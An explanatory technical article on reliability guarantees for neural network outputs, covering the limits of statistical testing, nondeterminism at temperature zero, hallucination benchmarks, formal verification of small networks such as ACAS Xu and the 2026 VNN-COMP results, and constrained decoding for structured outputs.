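# Reliability guarantees for neural network outputs

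## What a guarantee requires and why testing falls short

A reliability guarantee for a neural network is a justified claim that the network's answers meet a stated requirement, either on every input of a given kind or on all but a known fraction of them. Such claims are hard to support because a network learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a person wrote, and its users see only the questions and answers. This makes it a *black-box oracle*, a system that answers questions but whose inner workings give people no usable reasons for the answers. A good average score is not enough, because someone who acts on one answer needs to know whether that answer meets the requirement. Researchers have tried proving facts about the network itself, which works for small networks, and adding a separate check on its outputs. They do not yet know how much deterministic checks can guarantee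 about a model whose behaviour is statistical.

### What a network computes

A neural network takes a list of numbers as its input. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored constants, called *weights*, adds up the products, applies a simple function (such as replacing negative results with zero) and passes the results on. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets each weight during training. It repeatedly compares the network's outputs with examples and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

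A language model is a network of this sort applied to text. Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the tokens so far to compute the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A sampling procedure picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop repeats for every token in the answer, and no step in it checks the text against the facts. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the sampler picks a less probable token. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable one.

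Anyone who has the file can read every weight, but the weights don't show why the model gives a particular answer. In an ordinary program, a person can read a line that refuses a sale if the buyer's age is below 18 and see the reason for the refusal. A weight of 0.0173 can't be read this way, since it contributes to many unrelated answers and its effect on each depends on what millions or billions of other weights do with the same input. Tracing the arithmetic behind one answer gives a complete record of how it was computed, but no step that a person could accept or dispute as a reason. Exact mathematical analysis of the weights is possible in principle, but the computation required grows steeply with the model's size. Asking the model to explain itself produces more text from the same sampling loop, and that text needs checking too.

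### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose someone planning a wedding gives a language model the guest list and asks for it in alphabetical order.

The *specification* is the precise statement of what an output must satisfy to count as correct. For the guest list, it requires that no name come earlier in the alphabet than the name above it, and that the output contain exactly the names in the input, each the same number of times. The second requirement is easy to forget, but without it an empty list would count as correct.

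A *checker* is a procedure, separate from the model, that accepts or rejects an output. A few lines of conventional code can check the guest list without access to the model. They compare each name with its neighbour and then tick the names off against the original.

*Soundness* means that the checker never accepts a wrong output, or does so only with a small, stated probability. A checker that looks only at the order of a guest list is unsound, because it accepts a list that is missing a guest. The share of wrong outputs that a checker accepts is its *false acceptance rate*. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. *Completeness* means that every correct output has some form that the checker will accept, if necessary with a *certificate*, which is extra information that makes the answer easy to confirm. A checker that rejects any list with two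 guests called Maria Rossi is incomplete, but the only harm is that the planner has to sort the list by hand.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold: the checker's code, the computer that runs it, and the specification. The approach is attractive mainly because the model is not part of the trusted base. The specification is the difficult part, because improving the checker cannot reveal a mistake in it. If the planner wanted the guests listed by surname but wrote a rule about first names, the checker will keep accepting useless lists.

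A *worst-case guarantee* holds for every input in a stated set, such as "the model correctly sorts any list of up to 200 names." An *average-case guarantee* concerns the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, for which the output is right, such as "the model correctly sorts 99.9% of the guest lists from weddings at this hotel." The average-case guarantee does not identify which one list in a thousand the model sorts incorrectly, and it no longer applies if the hotel starts hosting academic conferences. If a sound checker is added, every list that passes is correctly sorted, regardless of how the model works internally, and the model's accuracy affects only how often a list passes.

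### The untested input

To get the worst-case guarantee from testing instead of the checker, the planner would have to test the model on every possible input. This is impractical even for the smallest version of the task, which has two names of four letters each. At eight bits a letter, the input is 64 bits long, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

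Restricting the allowed characters makes exhaustive testing feasible only for short inputs. If only the 26 lower-case letters may appear, the two names allow about 2 × 10¹¹ combinations, and the same machine can test them all in three and a half minutes. That would give a real worst-case guarantee. Adding a third name increases the time to three years, and a fourth increases it to 1.4 million years. For a language model, exhaustive testing is impractical even for very short prompts, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ different four-token prompts.

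Choosing the tests cleverly does not solve this problem. For any set of tests that leaves out at least one input, there are two functions that agree on every test but differ on the omitted input, where one is right and the other is wrong. The planner cannot tell from the test results which one she has, so she needs some knowledge beyond the tests. An engineer who has seen a bridge carry forty tonnes can infer that it will carry thirty, because physics relates the two loads. No comparable law relates a network's answer on one guest list to its answer on the next. Networks do usually apply what they learned to new inputs, which is why people use them, but good performance on average does not guarantee a correct answer on any particular input.

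### How much a clean test record is worth

Testing does work for average-case claims, and the amount of testing required is easy to calculate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli set up the problem in a way that fits neural networks well. Software does not wear out. It is either right or wrong on a given input, and the randomness comes from the environment that supplies the inputs. If each input has probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

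The chance that n independent tests all pass is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 0.05, because at any higher rate a clean run would occur less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n. Three thousand clean tests thus support a claim of at most one failure in a thousand, while a claim of at most one in a billion needs about three billion.

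Those tests must also come from the conditions of use, the assumption most likely to fail. A planner who tests on three billion weddings learns little about conferences. Someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, which Butler and Finelli point out can make a test slower than the operation it imitates. Judging three billion answers at one minute each would take a person 5,700 years of unbroken work. An automatic checker would remove that work, but a planner who has a sound checker can run it on every answer and has much less need of the bound.

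Butler and Finelli were concerned with aircraft and reactors, which usually had to have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. A probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. On average, it would take about 1.14 million years to see a single failure when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

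They also found no way around the problem by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment they re-examined, a program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after one bug was removed and below 0.001 after six were removed. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, and finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years.

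The benefit of redundancy depends on whether the redundant programs fail independently. If three separately written programs vote, each with a failure probability of one in a million per run, and their failures are independent, two of them fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. Testing cannot establish independence at that level. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they saw far more coincident errors than independence predicts. Trusting the majority answer of three language models raises the same doubt, since models trained on much the same text probably share mistakes.

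Testing is more practical for systems that people consult rarely and can test quickly. By Butler and Finelli's figures, about 16 months of testing could show that a program meets the 10⁻⁹ target if it handles one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. They set this case aside because such systems are seldom real-time, but it applies to some uses of a language model, provided a machine can judge the answers.

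Littlewood wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the drafters of IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, recommend probabilistic testing but concede that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

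### Repeatable answers and correct answers

The argument so far has treated the model as a function that gives one answer per input, but deployed language models often give different answers to the same prompt. Above temperature zero, this happens because the sampler picks tokens at random. At temperature zero, the same prompt should give the same text every time, but in practice it frequently does not.

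A 2025 experiment in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the variation in answers to the size of the batch in which a server processes many users' requests together. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, so other people's traffic alters the last digits of a user's token probabilities. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, that is enough to change which one is chosen, and the text that follows then differs. The paper also found that a language model's ordinary computation does not depend on the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, which is a popular explanation for the variation. Given exactly the same set of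 requests, the server returns the same answers.

Researchers sent one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. The researchers then rewrote the low-level routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 responses came out identical. The new routines were slower. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better version of them.

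Queens is part of New York City, so both birthplaces were right even though the answers differed. A perfectly repeatable model can also be wrong. If it gives Boston as Feynman's birthplace, it will do so every time. Repeatability still helps testers because it ensures that users will get the same answer seen in the test. Without it, even testing every prompt would not show what the model will answer when the system is busier.

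### Answering without knowing

A model that declined whenever it lacked the answer would need less outside checking, but the strongest models of late 2026 often answer anyway. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 open-answer questions that each model gets once (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and questions not attempted (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*). A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer half the times it failed to give the right one, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

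In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at their maximum effort settings, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported worse rates for OpenAI's next models, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, even though GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2.

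Knowing more and guessing less are evidently separate skills. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, so its 11% comes to just under 5% of all questions answered wrongly. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores work out to roughly 65% right and 17% wrong. A ranking by accuracy alone would put Opus ahead, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as Carbon.

A model can filter its own output by declining to answer. A hallucination rate of 59% means, roughly, that it let through 59% of the answers it should have withheld. Even a perfect score on 3,000 questions would, by the 3/n rule, support a failure rate of about one in a thousand at best, and only for questions like those in the set.

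## Proving properties of small networks

A trained network is a fixed formula, so a program can calculate what it does to a whole range of inputs at once. This lets a proof cover more inputs than anyone could test. Such a program, called a *verifier*, takes a network, a set of inputs and a requirement on the outputs, and tries either to prove that every input in the set meets the requirement or to find one that doesn't. A proof gives a worst-case guarantee about the network itself. Much of the work on verifiers has used one example, a set of small networks that help drones avoid other aircraft.

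### Collision advice from 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system. It advises an aircraft whether to turn when another one, the intruder, comes near. Its designers first stored the advice in a lookup table, which needed over 2 GB of memory, a worrying amount for certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with neural networks that fit in 3 MB.

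*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers: the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories, "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, nearly all of them weights, and 300 *ReLU units*, which replace negative numbers with zero (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)).

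Engineers had previously tested this kind of system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the 3/n rule, even if those tests had produced no failures, they would only support an upper bound of about two in a million on the failure rate.

One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tried to prove is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". Written as constraints, it covers every input with

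- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction to the intruder between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, where 0 is straight ahead
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where π is head-on
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second
- intruder speed of at least 960 feet per second

and it requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest of the five scores. The system's operating limits cap the heading and the speeds, so the inputs form a five-dimensional box. A verifier searches that box for a violation, and the property holds if it can show that there is none.

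### Bounds and splits

A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show how the search works:

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x), for x between 0 and 1.

Suppose the property is y ≤ 0.6. A person may notice that y is the distance from x to 0.5 and so never exceeds 0.5, but a verifier has to prove the property by calculation.

*Bound propagation* carries a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. Since x lies in [0, 1], x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and the first ReLU turns that into [0, 0.5]. The second unit also gives [0, 0.5]. Adding the two ranges gives y ≤ 1, which is true but too weak to prove the property. The bound is loose because the method treats the two ranges as independent, although both units share the same x. For y to reach 1, x would have to be 1 in the first unit and 0 in the second.

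*Branch and bound* deals with this by splitting the problem and bounding each part separately. For x in [0, 0.5], the first unit's input is never positive, so it outputs 0, and the second outputs at most 0.5, so y ≤ 0.5. For x in [0.5, 1], the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 0.5, which gives the same bound. The two halves cover every input, so y never exceeds 0.5, and therefore y ≤ 0.6 holds everywhere.

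Loose bounds can leave a question open but, with exact arithmetic, they cannot lead to a false proof. A verifier that keeps splitting until it has either a proof or a counterexample is an *exact verifier*, meaning that it settles every question if it has enough time. (The research literature says "complete".)

### Up to 2ⁿ cases

The split at 0.5 worked because it fixed the state of both units. A ReLU unit is *active* when it passes its input through and *inactive* when it outputs zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and linear programming, a fast standard technique, can check whether it breaks a linear requirement.

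A unit is undecided if its input could be positive or negative. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases to check, so n undecided units can require up to 2ⁿ cases. If all 300 units of an ACAS Xu network were undecided, the maximum would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

Before 2017, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, handled 300 units by delaying splits, in which a verifier considers a unit's active and inactive cases separately. It extended the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming, to let a unit's assigned values temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It then repaired the violations one at a time, and split on a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to decide all the others.

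Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks to which the property applied in under eight hours, with an average of 1,240 splits per network. Another property, about the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, took four and a half days for 41 networks, and the tool timed out on the other four. Reluplex also found a real defect, an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table, and the researchers planned to fix it by retraining. A third property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the specification.

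The same paper proves that verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. This means that a short certificate is enough to confirm a violation quickly, but a method that quickly found violations in every network would also quickly solve a huge family of other problems that have no known fast method. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, 1 − a computes "not a", and 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) computes "a or b or c". The network adds up the values of the clauses, and the puzzle has a solution if the total can equal the number of clauses.

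Network inputs can also be fractions, which the construction must exclude. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the part meant to do this did not exclude any. They replaced that part with the worked example minus one half, ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) − ½, which equals zero only when x is 0 or 1. Requiring it to be zero for each of n inputs leaves 2ⁿ combinations, any of which might solve the puzzle. They also repaired the claim about certificates. An input may be a real number too long to write down, so the certificate instead lists which units are active. This list is always short, and linear programming can check the rest.

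*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), the journal version, shows that the problem stays at least this hard with a single hidden layer and one output, and also when the weights take just three values. This hardness result concerns the worst case, so a method could still be fast on most networks people actually train.

### Lines instead of ranges

The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, avoids most splits by tracking how each unit depends on the input. It bounds an undecided unit's output between two straight lines. If the unit's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l) and at least αz for any slope α between 0 and 1.

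In the worked example, l = −0.5 and u = 0.5 for both units. The upper line is 0.5x for the first unit and 0.5 − 0.5x for the second. When the verifier adds them, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 0.5. The verifier can therefore prove the property without the split that plain ranges required.

The lower bound on y depends on the slopes of the lower lines. With α = 1 for the first unit and α = 0 for the second, the bound is x − 0.5, which can be as low as −0.5. With equal slopes, the two lines cancel and the bound is 0, the true minimum. The α in the tool's name refers to a procedure that adjusts these slopes across the whole network to get the tightest bound. The β refers to a method for using the conditions created by a split, such as "this unit is active", when calculating the bounds. Graphics processors speed up the calculation.

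The gap between the upper and lower lines widens with the range of z, and the resulting errors build up over many layers, so hard problems still need splits. The developers have therefore also worked on reducing the number of remaining cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a new component that removes parts of a region where no violation is possible. For one type of problem, in which networks certify that a control system is stable, the component cut both the problem size and the running time by over half.

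### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, began in 2020 and still uses the ACAS Xu networks. α,β-CROWN won in 2025 and 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, which the organisers ran on cloud machines of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

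A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for a timeout or an "unknown". It lost 150 points for an incorrect result, so guessing raised its expected score only if more than about 94% of its guesses were right. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, which gave a benchmark of 12 instances the same weight as one of 1,080.

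α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, or 93.8%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. That left 6.2% unsolved, including one on which it incurred a penalty. On ACAS Xu, it and two other tools solved all 186 instances, with a limit of 116 seconds each. These included the five on which Reluplex had run out of time in 2017.

Vibecheck placed second, solving 3,108 instances without a penalty. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

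A counterexample is more trustworthy than a claim that a property holds, because the organisers can check it by running the network on it. Verifiers don't have to prove that a property holds, and the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept the claim unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Trusting the claim therefore means trusting the verifier's code, which does contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, and nnenum had 58. The organisers' longer-term goal is to require a proof that separate software can check.

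On a benchmark of vision transformers, which are image classifiers built like language models, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while no other tool reported more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that wrongly reported a proof for every instance would probably not have been caught. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Its 77 extra proofs may be right, but the competition provides little evidence that they are.

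### Size and difficulty

*Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026) summarizes the field by saying that verification "scales to models with 100M+ params". This is true of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the winner's results on five of the benchmarks show that parameter count is a poor guide to whether a network can be verified.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
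|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (control stability) | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN proved every VGGNet16 property but failed on 77 of the 200 for vision transformers with about one two-thousandth as many parameters. Even the 275-parameter network was hard for some tools. PyRAT, which came third overall, solved only 8 of its 80 instances.

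The set of inputs explains part of this. Some of the VGGNet16 properties let only one pixel vary, so most units probably stay active or stay inactive across the whole set. The vision transformer properties let all 3,072 input values vary at once, and those networks contain operations that are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU. The transformer benchmark also excludes images that a basic method could already verify, so 77 in 200 overstates how often a verifier would fail on ordinary images.

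Katz and colleagues had already measured how the size of the input region affects proof time for a single ACAS Xu network. They checked whether the network's advisory for one input stayed the same when each of the input's five numbers changed by up to a given amount. The proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

Another 2026 benchmark, Relusplitter, keeps the region and the property fixed. Its software rewrites a network into one that computes the same function but has more undecided units, which makes the property harder to prove. The difficulty of proving a property therefore depends partly on how the network represents its function.

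### Stable answers and correct answers

Many of the competition's properties concern *local robustness*. A network is locally robust at an input if no change to that input, up to a stated size, alters the network's answer. For images, the stated size is usually a small limit on how much each colour value may change, such as 1/255 of its full range.

Robustness does not imply correctness. For example, a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust. The two vision transformers label about 60% of test images correctly, and a robustness proof for one of the other 40% would show only that the wrong label is stable.

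Researchers can combine the two requirements by counting the test images that a network labels correctly and a verifier proves robust. Ladner and colleagues report this figure for several networks trained to make such proofs easier. One network labelled 83.5% of 10,000 images correctly, and 66.0% of the images were both labelled correctly and proved robust to changes of up to 2/255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Each proof is a worst-case guarantee for the neighbourhood of one image, but the 66.0% is an average over a test set. A verifier can still prove that the label for a new photograph is stable, but it can't check that the label is correct, because nobody has supplied the correct one.

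When a network classifies text, a proof may also fail to cover some of the sentences people care about. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network of about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. One task is to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew a box around the resulting numbers, and a verifier checked whether the small network gives every point in the box the same, correct label. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of the 1,080 instances and refuted it for the other 662. Even where it found a proof, a rewording that the designers didn't think of may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model, and bounding what a language model itself writes requires other methods.

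### The aircraft outside the network

The ACAS Xu properties are more relevant because they concern the advice, but they still describe a single run of a network. In the head-on property, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same altitude, they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move the aircraft sideways by little more than 20 feet in that time, but a near mid-air collision is normally defined as a horizontal distance under 500 feet. The property is a reasonable check on consistency, but a network can satisfy it without preventing a collision.

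A proof that the aircraft stay apart must account for how they move, as *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues. Bak and Tran did this for the early prototype in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which left a finite number of inputs to run through the networks. They then worked backwards from every possible near-collision, one second at a time, to see whether any path led back to the aircraft being more than 60,760 feet apart.

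Bak and Tran refined the grid until they found cases in which the original networks, without any rounding, also led to collisions. This happened even with perfect sensors, instant compliance with each advisory and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They proved the rounded version safe under tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed.

This doesn't contradict the earlier proofs, which were about narrower properties. It also doesn't show that any aircraft in service is unsafe, because the networks came from an early prototype. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* uses imitations of ACAS X because parts of the system were not public in 2019. Any proof about collisions also adds the aircraft model to the trusted base, and a backup controller that can override the network would need such a model too.

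### Rounded arithmetic

Most proofs treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every step. The verifier usually rounds too. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness.

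VNN-COMP ran into the problem when judging counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by up to a small tolerance. Suppose the property in the worked example is y ≤ 0.5 for x between 0 and 1, which is true. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit x = 1.00005, for which y is 0.50005, and get credit for refuting the property. Another tool could get credit for proving it, because the tolerance had in effect changed the property the first tool had to refute.

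In 2026, the organisers required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly, so they would reject x = 1.00005. They ran each submitted input through one fixed version of standard software and checked the output. If the output broke the property outright, the counterexample counted as correct, and a tool that had claimed a proof could lose 150 points. If it broke the property only when they allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample got full points, but no other tool lost any. In the example, x = 1 would fall into this second group, since y is then exactly 0.5. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the reference software rounds too, and a result very close to the limit can depend on which software computes it.

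Leaving a margin, such as proving y ≤ 0.5 when y ≤ 0.6 would do, protects against ordinary rounding errors but not against a network designed to exploit them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the precision and order of the computer's additions and behave differently accordingly. These networks misled every verifier in the study. The order of addition can vary in practice, as it did in the Thinking Machines experiment. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but someone who gets a network from a stranger cannot rely on these verifiers to rule out this behavior.

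## Enforcing or bounding a property of a model's responses

The verifiers described so far handle networks that give one fixed output for each input, but a language model's next-token probabilities allow an enormous number of responses to a single prompt. Those probabilities also make other kinds of guarantee possible. *Constrained decoding* uses them to rule out every response that breaks a required format. BEAVER, a newer program, calculates bounds on how often responses will pass a check, without changing them.

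### Masking and renormalising

Software that reads a model's output usually needs it in a fixed format. A common one is JSON, which stores data as named fields. A *schema* specifies the output's form by listing the fields and the type of value each can hold.

Suppose a model is copying a receipt into JSON, and the schema requires the price to be a number. After writing the field name "price", the model gives a probability of 0.50 to a quotation mark (which would start a piece of text), 0.30 to the digit 4, 0.15 to a dollar sign and 0.05 to the digit 5. A parser, a program that tracks the output's position in the grammar, works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. Here, only the digits could. The decoder *masks* the other two tokens by setting their probabilities to zero. The remaining probabilities sum to 0.35, so the decoder *renormalises* them by dividing each by 0.35, which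 gives 0.86 for the 4 and 0.14 for the 5. The sampler picks one of these digits, and the procedure repeats for the next token.

If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at that step, the new probability of t is p(t)/Z if t is allowed and zero otherwise.

Every output that the model finishes in this way fits the schema, whatever the prompt and however poor the model. This worst-case guarantee depends on the schema, the parser and the masking code being correct, but not on the model. It covers only the form of the output, so a price of 5.98 fits the schema even if the receipt shows 4.98.

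The method needs the probabilities of all the tokens. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) pointed out that services such as OpenAI's did not give these to their customers. The companies now run the method on their own servers. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* promises responses that fit the customer's schema unless the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches its token limit before finishing. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists the same two exceptions for Claude and adds that Claude may return a value from a fixed list with different capitalisation. Software can detect a refusal or an unfinished response by the code that comes with it, but no code marks a capitalisation error.

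Claude's version also can't enforce every schema rule. It can require a guest's age to be a whole number but can't require it to be below 120, and it can require a list to have at least one item but can't require at least two. Afterwards, customers have to use ordinary code to check the rules it can't enforce. Complicated schemas may fail to compile, because each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar and the service stops compiling after 180 seconds.

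### Valid form, wrong content

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five open-weight models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function. Without constraints, the models' outputs matched the required schema on 11 to 14 tasks, depending on the model. When either of two popular tools, Outlines or XGrammar, constrained the decoding, every model's output matched the schema on all 14 tasks.

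The content improved too, because some of the wrong answers were wrong only in form. Two models had written the receipt's prices as text, such as "$4.98". Masking made them write the number 4.98 instead, which raised their scores on that task from zero to full marks.

Another task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. The smallest model made only the search call, with or without masking, and the schema allowed this because it required only one call. A model with a billion parameters made both calls and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A stricter schema could have required the second call, but it could not have ensured that the email's content was useful.

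Fourteen tasks are too few for precise percentages, but these cases show that the guarantee covers an output's format and not its correctness. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the concerning case as "wrong answer, valid schema". A malformed output usually makes the receiving program stop with an error, whereas the program accepts a wrong answer that fits the schema.

### Whether masking makes answers worse

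Several earlier papers attributed lower accuracy to constrained decoding, especially when models had to reason inside a JSON field. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking the final answer can't lower accuracy if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and the grammar allows the correct answer. At each step, masking removes the tokens the grammar forbids and divides the probability of each allowed token by the total probability of all allowed tokens. That total is never more than 1, so the probability of the whole correct answer either rises or stays the same.

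The proof doesn't extend to grammars that also restrict the reasoning. Such grammars may exclude useful reasoning as well as bad reasoning, so accuracy can rise or fall. When Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", accuracy generally rose, but one model did 6.6% worse on a set of competition mathematics problems.

The experiments on the final answer agree with the proof. In one task, a model had to join the last letters of four names, and a second model extracted the answer from the first model's reasoning. Restricting the extracted answer to exactly four letters raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. Most of the gains across the experiments came from using knowledge about the answer, such as its length, rather than from enforcing the format alone.

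The accuracy loss that earlier papers found is real, but it seems to come mainly from the prompt. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports a similar loss with and without masking when models receive the same request for a format. Only three of the 72 combinations of model, task and format showed a loss that appeared with masking alone. This matters for hosted services too, because Anthropic automatically adds a description of the format to the prompt. However, it leaves the model's thinking unconstrained, which should reduce the loss.

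*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which the model drafts an answer without constraints and then writes a constrained version based on the draft. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 15.24% to 39.0% for a model with a billion parameters.

The grammar must allow the correct answer, but a grammar for computer programs can easily fail to do so because it may leave out parts of the programming language. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that the benefit of constraining the output depends on how well the grammar matches the language, and that when they match, small models gain more than large ones.

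Estimates of how much time constraints add vary widely, and the choice of software evidently matters a great deal. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), constrained models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as models with a plain prompt. Chavan found that XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%, while Outlines slowed most models by 9% to 13% and needed up to 19.5 seconds to prepare one schema. A newer method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) is nearly as fast as unconstrained generation but has to process each grammar in advance.

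### How masking distorts the choice

Masking removes tokens that can't lead to a valid output, but it doesn't account for how likely the model is to produce a valid output after each remaining token. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the model continues validly with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. The grammar allows both tokens, so masking leaves their probabilities unchanged, and 60% of outputs begin with A. Later masks then force all of those outputs into valid continuations, which had a total probability of only 0.1 after A.

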